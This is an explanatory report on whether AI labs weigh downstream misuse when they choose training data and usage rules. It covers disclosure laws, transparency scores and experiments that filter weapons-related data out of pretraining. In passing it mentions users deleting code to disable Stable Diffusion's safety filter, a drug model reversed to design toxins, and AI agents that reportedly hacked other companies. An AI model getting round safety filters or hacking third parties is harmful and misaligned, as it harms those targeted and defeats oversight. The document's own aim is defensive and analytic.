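# Whether AI labs consider downstream misuse when choosing training data and permitted uses

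## The two decisions, and what would show that misuse was considered

AI labs, the companies and research groups that train AI models, make two decisions that affect how other people can later use those models. They choose the data and tasks a model learns from, and they choose which uses of the finished model to permit. Either decision can take account of downstream misuse, which is harmful use of a model or dataset by someone else after it is built or released. For example, a lab might remove dangerous material from the training data or ban weapons development in its terms of service. Labs often say they consider misuse, but it is much harder for an outsider to establish whether they did so before making a decision and whether it changed what they decided.

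A drug discovery case published in 2022 shows that developers can fail to consider misuse at all. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, had built a model that designs molecules for new medicines and avoids toxic ones. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited the company to speak about how such technology could be used for harm. To prepare, its researchers changed the model to seek toxicity instead, and it produced designs for toxic molecules, none of which they made. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from one co-author's university, quotes the team as saying of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". Even the company's earlier work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led them to consider it.

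The researchers presented their oversight as typical of their field. They wrote that their colleagues have no training in considering misuse and that machine-learning research does not require anyone to consider it. Their admission is good evidence because it reflects badly on them. It also shows that a benign purpose is weak evidence of foresight. The company had modelled toxicity in order to avoid it, and nobody asked what else the model could do until an outside invitation prompted the question.

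### How a model is made

More people work on the larger models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to guide, divides the work into six stages. The right-hand column below marks the choices that are relevant to misuse.

| Stage | What happens | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
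| Data collection and curation | Developers gather text, images and other material, clean it and remove duplicates | Which sources to use and what to filter out |
| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples | When to start, and on which version of the data |
| Post-training | Developers refine the model with examples, feedback and graded tasks | Which skills to teach and which answers to reward |
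| System integration | Developers add a chat window, web access, other tools and filters | Which requests and answers to block |
| Release | Customers get access, or anyone may download the model | Who may use it, and for what |
| Monitoring and updates | Developers study how people use the system and correct faults | What to watch for and how to respond |

In practice the stages overlap, and different organisations sometimes carry them out, so the company that writes the rules of use may have had no say in the original training data.

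Post-training deserves attention as well as the data collected for pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human judgement or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. In choosing these tasks, the developer also chooses which abilities to train. A lab that rewards a model for finding flaws in software gets a model that helps defenders repair them and may help attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, so an inquiry that looked only at the web pages a lab collected would miss a growing part of how models gain their abilities.

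The two decisions also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A lab that regrets its choice of data must repeat some of that work or try to suppress what the model has learned, whereas it can rewrite a rule of use at any time. Labs therefore choose pretraining data when it is easiest to change but when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

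### Misuse, secondary use and dual-use

Misuse implies intent. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful depends on people's values, and keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, treats misuse risk as a combination of how likely a deliberate harm is and how large it would be.

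Secondary use is broader, covering any use of data or a capability for a purpose other than the one it was collected or built for, whether or not the use is harmful. For example, a hospital allows a secondary use, and probably a good one, when it lets researchers train a diagnostic model on scans it took to treat patients. Dual-use describes a thing rather than an act. A dataset or model is dual-use if it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The drug-discovery model was dual-use as soon as it worked. Reversing its goal for a conference talk was a secondary use, and would have become misuse only if somebody had meant to do harm with the designs.

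Official usage can be narrower. In its draft, the institute uses "dual-use foundation model" only for models that were trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model counts even if safeguards stop ordinary users from reaching those abilities. The definition excludes small, specialised models like the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse such models too.

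### Leaving data out, forbidding a use, restricting access

Anderljung and Hazell distinguish three responses to misuse that people often confuse: interventions on which models developers produce, what people may use them for, and who gets access. Virus genomes, the complete genetic sequences of viruses, illustrate the difference. They help scientists understand diseases and prepare for outbreaks, but a model trained on them might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

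A developer can remove the sequences of viruses that infect humans before training, as the makers of some biological models have done. The model then handles those viruses badly, and no prompt can bring out an ability it lacks. Everyone loses that ability, including vaccine researchers, but only until someone trains the model on the missing data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which draws on an interview with Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, raises the concern that third parties can do this with viral data that remains online. The approach also assumes that a model's abilities stay close to what its data contains. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) state this assumption openly in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* and say they would have to revise their proposals if biological models turned out to generalise well enough from limited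 kinds of data.

The developer can instead train on all the genomes and forbid the dangerous use. Its usage policy, the published rules for customers, prohibits designing pathogens. The model still has the ability, so the rule works only as far as the developer can detect and stop violations. Developers typically do this with classifiers, automated systems that sort requests or answers into harmful and harmless. Legitimate researchers keep a capable tool, but the classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Anderljung and Hazell found in 2023 that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Controls are weaker still when users have their own copy of the model. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines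 of code.

Restricting access controls who can reach the data and the ability but leaves both in existence. The restriction may apply to the model or to the genomes themselves. For models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify it. For data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels. The lowest, which holds the vast majority of biological data, carries no restrictions, while the highest holds data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would bring their code to a secure computing facility and take away only results that had passed a check. A database operator,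 a funder or a government often decides who gets access to data, and the AI lab may have no part in the decision.

The responses can support one another. A model trained without certain genomes is harder to retrain for harm if outsiders cannot easily obtain those genomes, and Bloomfield and colleagues think this would ease concerns about releasing some models openly. But evidence that a lab has adopted one response doesn't show that it has adopted another. For example, a rule against designing pathogens shows that somebody considered misuse when writing the rules, but the same lab may never have checked how many virus genomes its training data contained.

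### Three levels of evidence

The weakest evidence that a lab considered misuse is a statement that it did. A documented review is stronger, and the strongest evidence is a decision that the lab changed because of misuse, to its own disadvantage.

A statement is a sentence in which a developer says it took misuse into account. It may appear in a policy, a blog post or a system card, which is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. Statements are easy to write, and a lab can publish the same words whether it deliberated for months or added them on the day of release.

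A documented review records who examined which risk, when, and with what result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft gives a fair idea of what a good review would contain. Before training, the developer forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models already in use. It then lists possible threats and identifies, for each, who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, where in that chain the model would help, and what harm would follow. It estimates likelihood and impact, counting only what the model adds to tools that a wrongdoer already has. The developer keeps the list, an explanation of how it chose the threats, and a plan for updating them. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, adapts a similar procedure for life science institutions. That procedure starts with identifying the concern,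 continues with weighing risks against benefits, and ends with a decision that reviewers revisit. The date of the record matters because a review that began after pretraining cannot have influenced the pretraining data, though it may have influenced the safeguards or the release.

The strongest evidence that a lab considered misuse is a decision in which it gave up something because of misuse, such as useful data, a capability that customers wanted, or an earlier release. This reasoning resembles that of a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. The brief defines a costly signal as a statement or action that brings the sender a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down or fails to deliver. The loss may come at the outset or later, and the sender can sometimes recover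 part of it. By this definition, a public promise can count as evidence too. A specific promise that others can check, and that would embarrass the lab if it broke it, is stronger evidence than a general statement about taking safety seriously.

Giving up useful data doesn't by itself show that a lab considered misuse, because labs leave out data for many reasons. A lab might discard a large collection of scientific papers because it fears a copyright suit or because the text was badly scanned. An omission counts as a decision changed by misuse only if there is evidence of why the lab made it, as well as of what the lab gave up.

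The levels also don't always come in order. Pannu told Axios that, for lack of expert-backed guidance, some frontier developers "make their best guess" and voluntarily leave viral data out. That is a real sacrifice, but the review behind it may have been thin. Another lab could study a dataset carefully, conclude that the danger is slight, and use it as planned. It would have considered misuse fully, but there would be no changed decision to find. The scale therefore ranks how much an outsider can infer, not how well a lab acted.

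### Why outsiders seldom see a changed decision

A decision not to train on something leaves few traces. A model may be weak at virology because its makers chose to exclude virology data or because they never collected much of it. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the original plan, the objection to it and the revised plan, which companies normally keep internal.

Labs have reasons to keep them there, and some are legitimate. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies must sometimes protect trade secrets, while noting that this makes independent study harder. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to copyright litigation, which gives developers a motive to say as little as possible about how they built their datasets. An exact list of what a lab removed as too dangerous would also be useful to people seeking to cause harm, and the U.S. AI Safety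 Institute's draft would let developers share sensitive details only with national security authorities. Datasets are also hard to monitor physically. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, note that large-scale computing needs data centres and specialised hardware, while a dataset can travel on a hard drive.

Publishing more would not necessarily solve the problem. Orr complains that disclosures describe what is in a dataset but hardly ever why it is there. People build datasets by trial and error, and the documentation they write afterwards presents their many improvised choices as a clean sequence of steps. Readers cannot tell from the documentation whether anyone raised misuse at the time, or whether the author later gave misuse as the reason for a choice made on other grounds.

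This is also why a document's silence about misuse doesn't prove that the lab considered it or that it didn't. Silence is weak evidence when a lab that considered misuse would be about as likely to stay silent as one that hadn't. That is probably the case for training data at present, because most developers say so little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. If a lab removed virus genomes from its training data and told only its government, its public documents would look much like those of a lab that had never considered misuse.

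A company's failure to mention misuse is more informative when the company is otherwise open. IBM scored 95 on the same index, so if its account of how it processed its data gave every purpose except preventing misuse, a reader could reasonably suspect that concern about misuse had played little part. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, so the same omission by either would be hard to distinguish from its general reticence.

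## What developers publish about their training data

Researchers proposed two standard forms for documenting AI in the late 2010s, and both prompted developers to think about harmful uses. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned the data. They list its past and possible uses, describe anything about its composition that might cause harm in later use, and name any tasks it should not be used for.

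Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. The developer states the main intended uses and users, lists out-of-scope uses, and describes known risks, including especially fraught uses. Mitchell and colleagues asked less about training data because they accepted that developers might not be able to describe it in practice.

A candid answer to these questions is good evidence that the author had thought about misuse by the time of writing, though not necessarily before collecting the data. Many developers never fill in either form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study that found model cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

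The largest developers now publish system cards, which can be far longer than the original model cards but are not necessarily more informative about data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, with detailed tests on weapons, hacking and influence campaigns. Its general account of training data is one paragraph, which lists public web pages, public and private datasets and AI-generated data, and mentions cleaning methods "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean filtering out dangerous biology or just spam.

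### Sources, filters and exclusions

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their data more fully in summaries that EU law requires: Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The table below compares these summaries with xAI's older *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which does not use their template.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | xAI, Grok 4 Fast |
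|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public datasets, its own web crawler, licensed and other private data, data from users who allow it, AI-generated data, physical texts | Public datasets, its own web crawler, partners' data, user data subject to opt-outs, AI-generated data, material by hired professionals | Public internet data, third parties, users or contractors, internally generated data |
| Filtering for hazardous content | Illegal content only | Illegal content, plus filtering for "safety", which OpenAI does not define | Filtering for "safety", which xAI does not define |
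| Reasons for exclusion | Illegality, website owners' objections | Illegality, website owners' objections, piracy, personal information, quality, "safety" | Quality, "safety" |
| Datasets considered but rejected | None named | None named | None named |

All three developers describe their sources mainly by type. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but neither says whether it kept the virology papers or hacking forums in it. Google's categories identify who supplied the material but not its subject. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary from the European think tank Open Future, quotes a passage from the Gemini 3 Pro model card in which Google lists data that it acquires or generates in the course of business, data from its workforce, and AI-generated data.

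OpenAI is more specific about copyright than about safety when it describes its training data. It cites "safety" for its text, images, audio and video but doesn't explain what it removed. For pirate sites, it names the list it consults, the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy. OpenAI can therefore state a specific reason for exclusion publicly, and it did so on a subject where rightsholders could sue.

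xAI's own tests suggest that its filtering left much hazardous knowledge in place. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 Fast correctly answered 85.2% of the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, on which guessing would score about 25%. xAI counts on refusals, standing instructions to the model and filters on users' requests to keep that knowledge from being misused. The score doesn't reveal whether xAI tried to remove dangerous biology and failed or never tried, but it is a reason not to read "safety" as meaning that the material is gone.

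The empty bottom row matters most for judging whether misuse affected a decision. If a lab had rejected a dataset it wanted because the data was too dangerous, that would be the strongest level of evidence. The references to safety filtering are statements, the weakest level, because they include neither a standard for removing data nor a record of anyone applying one.

Developers sometimes volunteer more information elsewhere. OpenAI has described filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss, its downloadable models, and Anthropic states in the Opus 5 system card that it did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. Anthropic has also published an experiment on removing weapons-related material before pretraining, but it does not indicate in its summary for Opus 5 whether it used the method on that model.

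Developers who release a model's parameters don't necessarily disclose its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This matters for misuse because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so outsiders have more reason to ask what went into it.

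### The EU's required summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must complete. The form covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not the data is under copyright.

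The Commission designed the form mainly to help people exercise their legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data. It also hopes the form will help researchers assess "potential risks and harms associated with the data used", which is the closest its stated aims come to addressing misuse.

In the first part of the summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic identifies the model and selects a size band for each kind of data. It ticks the highest band for both text, more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and images, more than 1 billion. The bands are very broad, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also apply to the data after processing, so a reader cannot work out how much the developer removed.

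The second part covers sources, and two of its questions could reveal something about misuse. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part. Anthropic names Common Crawl and mentions specialised datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, but doesn't explain how it selected from them. The Commission also asks for a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. Anthropic instead describes types of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and says they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. A list would mainly help rightsholders, but a biologist could also use it to check whether a major repository of pathogen research was on it.

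The third part deals with processing. The provider explains how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining and how it removes illegal content. The European Commission has in mind child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works, and it expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. Scientific papers on how a virus spreads more easily are usually legal to publish, so a lab that removed them to prevent weapons work would not have to mention it.

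Anthropic answers the question on illegal content in one sentence, which refers to "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The form ends with an optional box for other relevant information about processing, where Anthropic could have described precautions against misuse. Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" there, and OpenAI wrote "N/A". These answers are weak evidence that the companies neglect misuse, because the Commission invites providers to use the box for matters that affect people's legal rights and never asks about misuse.

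### Audits and enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues developed the method, which breaks the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider has named its crawler. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance. The results feed into a transparency score, which covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and a usefulness score, which covers how easily people can find and understand it.

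In January 2026 the researchers searched for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. The five documents they could assess came mostly from smaller or public-interest projects, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none.

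| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The Chinese developers ByteDance and DeepSeek do about as badly as their American competitors, but the much better grades for Apertus show that a developer can complete the form well. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 56.45% for transparency and 48.92% for usefulness. It criticizes Anthropic for naming no individual dataset except Common Crawl, and for not listing the services from which it took user data or the models that generated its synthetic data. The lab's *GPT-5.5* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI,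 which scored 67.59% for transparency and 47.52% for usefulness.

These grades measure how well a developer answered the Commission's questions, so they reveal little about misuse. The data processing section of the Opus 5 summary scored 90% for transparency, though it has only one sentence on illegal content and leaves the optional box empty. A developer could earn full marks on that section without considering whether its data might help someone build a weapon.

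The prospect of enforcement seems to have changed behaviour more than the obligation did. Providers must publish a summary of a model's training data by the time the model reaches the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 there on 23 April 2026 but dated the first version of its summary 29 July, four days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The fine for a missing or deficient summary can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

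The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab notes that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule in particular. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office is separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, though lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies.

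Even strict enforcement of the summary rule would leave most questions about misuse unanswered. The AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the form correctly, and the European Commission has ruled out checking whether particular content went into a model. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and Mätzler reports that the August requests included extra questions about these duties. The answers may contain much better evidence on misuse than the public summaries, but they go to the regulator.

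### California's AB 2013

California passed a disclosure law, AB 2013, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level description of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians and have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The description includes where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

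AB 2013 comes slightly closer to covering misuse than the EU form does. Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A lab that removed pathogen research to make weapons harder to develop could give that as its purpose. But a lab could also answer that it processed the data to improve quality, and the law wouldn't require it to say whether it had considered misuse or decided against a dataset. The law also exempts systems whose only purpose is security, and those built for national defence and available only to federal bodies, although some of these may have obvious harmful uses.

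The law sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to check the descriptions. Anyone enforcing it would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. How useful the law is now therefore depends heavily on how much developers choose to write.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a broader comparison because its researchers choose their own questions. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

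Twenty of the 100 indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, including its five largest sources of each kind. Five cover properties of the data, such as size and subject matter, and whether an outside party has direct access to it. The remaining three cover how the company processed the data, by what techniques and for what purpose.

The question about purpose is the most likely of the three to reveal a concern about misuse. No data indicator covers datasets that a company considered and rejected. Elsewhere in the index, the researchers give companies credit for disclosing the risks they considered and the precautions they took, but count only precautions taken in post-training. A lab that removed hazardous material before pretraining would get no credit for that there.

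The data indicators are among 34 that cover how companies build their models, including computing power, energy and cost. The median company scored 6 out of 34. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored 3 or less, and Midjourney and Mistral scored 0. IBM scored the full 34, but the AI Accountability Lab could find no EU summary for four of IBM's recent Granite models.

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose downloadable models are among the most influential, averaged 30 out of 100 on the whole index. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers may want to know what is in a model before they build on it, so the difference could be due more to customer demand than to companies' attitudes to risk.

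The index is an imperfect measure of how much companies reveal. For 2025 the researchers made some questions stricter, replaced 55 indicators and left only nine unchanged, so the fall in the average score since the year before may overstate any real decline in disclosure. A company can also earn a point by disclosing very little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's detailed scoresheet, awards the point for data acquisition methods for a passage that lists general types of source, much like the one in the Opus 5 system card.

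### How much secrecy is justified

Developers' main argument for secrecy is commercial. The choice and mixture of data affect a model's quality, and a competitor could copy a published recipe without paying for the experiments behind it. xAI made a version of this argument in court when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013. The European Commission largely accepts this argument. It doesn't ask for the exact mixture of sources, requires little detail about licensed data, and lets providers leave private datasets unnamed unless they are already publicly known.

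Developers also withhold details of their training data to avoid copyright litigation, though they have less reason to say so. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. The risk of a similar settlement would discourage disclosure just as much at a company that had carefully screened its data for hazards.

The security argument is narrower but harder to dismiss. It holds that a list of what a lab removed would help attackers. It also applies to a filter's exact rules, which would help someone write material that gets past the filter. A developer has good reason to withhold both the list and the rules.

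Commercial and security concerns don't justify how little developers now publish. A developer could publish the broad categories of hazard it screened for, the share of documents it removed and how often its filter removed harmless ones by mistake. It could also say how many datasets it rejected over misuse concerns, without naming them. Competitors would learn little from this about what makes the model good, and attackers wouldn't learn which sources to look up.

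Developers already describe their handling of illegal material in this way. OpenAI says its measures may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. This description doesn't help anyone find the material, and an equally detailed description of filters for hazardous biology would be no more dangerous. IBM received full marks for disclosing the methods, purposes and techniques of its data processing, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose more.

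Naming an excluded category tells attackers what a downloadable model lacks, and so what data to add back, but anyone who has the model can find the same gap by asking it a few dozen questions. Developers could confidentially give a regulator or an outside auditor the details that would be of real help to attackers, such as filter rules and source names.

The least risky disclosure would be the dates when a lab decided what to screen its training data for and when it began pretraining. These dates would reveal nothing about the contents of the data, but outsiders could use them to tell whether the decision came early enough to affect what the model learned.

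## Experiments on leaving hazardous data out

Developers' brief references to "safety" filtering don't establish whether removing hazardous material from training data works. A lab can justify training on everything if filtering doesn't work, but it needs another reason if filtering works and has few drawbacks. Researchers have tested filtering by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing the models' knowledge.

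Four studies supply most of the evidence. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on leaving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reports a similar experiment on biology alone by researchers at EleutherAI (an open research group), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from several institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, then tested models that work with proteins instead of text, and published their results in October 2026.

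| Study | Subject removed | Size of the models, in parameters | Unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium", no figure given | Documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Documents |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Documents or single tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Protein sequences |

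### How filtering works

The basic procedure is much the same in all four studies:

1. The researchers define the hazard, with written rules or with examples of what to remove and what to keep.
2. A classifier gives every document a score for how hazardous it is likely to be. Training sets hold hundreds of millions of documents, so the classifier has to be cheap to run.
3. The researchers choose a threshold score.
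4. They remove everything above the threshold, and usually make up the lost volume with other data.
5. They train a model from scratch on the result.
6. They train a twin of the same design on the unfiltered data and give both models the same tests.

The experiments compare a model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so the filter is the likely cause of any large difference between the two.

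Because hazardous documents are rare, a classifier that catches most of them can also remove many more harmless ones. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 hazardous ones. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will remove 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and it will miss 50 hazardous ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would catch some of those 50 but remove even more harmless material.

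Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags). The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the example, recall is 0.95 but precision is 0.09, so the F1 score is about 0.16. The same classifier would score 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents. A high score on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform on the open web.

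### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of hazardous items occurred in a document. Another learned which words and word pairs were typical of hazardous text. A third was a small language model trained on labelled examples. The researchers also gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules and asked it to flag violations. The last method compared two models, one of which had been trained on a lot of weapons-related text. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document probably contained similar material.

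The researchers had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge that xAI also used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94.

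Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers scanned everything with the small model and, in one variant, added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. That variant failed to lower scores on the weapons questions. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered data, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the best classifier in the test. The small model filtered better on its own, and adding the list of names did not consistently improve it.

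Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question is short and keeps to one subject, whereas a web page can be long and mention something hazardous only in passing. They also suspect that harm in this area is hard to capture in written rules and easier to learn from examples. Either way, reporting an accurate classifier is not enough to show that a filter works, and the developer also has to train a model on the filtered data.

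O'Brien and colleagues used a different method to limit the computing needed for filtering. They had a language model extract terms from 24,453 scientific papers on weapons-related biology, then set aside any training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents passed this check. A small classifier could then review the rest and return harmless documents to the training set. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

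### How much the models lost

At the threshold that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop well outside the reported margin of 0.4 points on each score. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The researchers found no significant drop at this threshold in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose, although the mathematics results were noisy.

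The one-third cut amounted to only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, far less than a commercial model such as Grok 4 Fast. An experiment on a weak model can show that filtering has an effect, but it is a poor guide to how much knowledge would remain in a strong model after filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the test's biology questions, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. If Anthropic's models earned some of their points through such shortcuts, the filter may have removed more than a third of their real knowledge. To address the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer without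 seeing the others.

Their filters had a much larger effect than Anthropic's. On the second version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. But the researchers also threw out far more data. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they used only the list of terms, which removed 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless. They added the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens, which contained a larger share of instructive and specialised text. There it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

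This heavy filtering caused no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, adds that the model whose final phase did not use the classifier did slightly worse on general knowledge. The group concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That conclusion rests on standard benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that losing so much data may affect a model in ways those benchmarks miss.

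Experiments with protein language models showed a similar pattern. Scientists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans from the training data of some models, and all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of others. The widest filter removed only 4.8% of the entries.

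The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins and about as good at filling in others. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

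Filtering mainly worsened predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly changed those for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had the furthest to fall. An average over all viruses can therefore hide that a filter has barely changed predictions for a particular one.

### Single tokens and larger models

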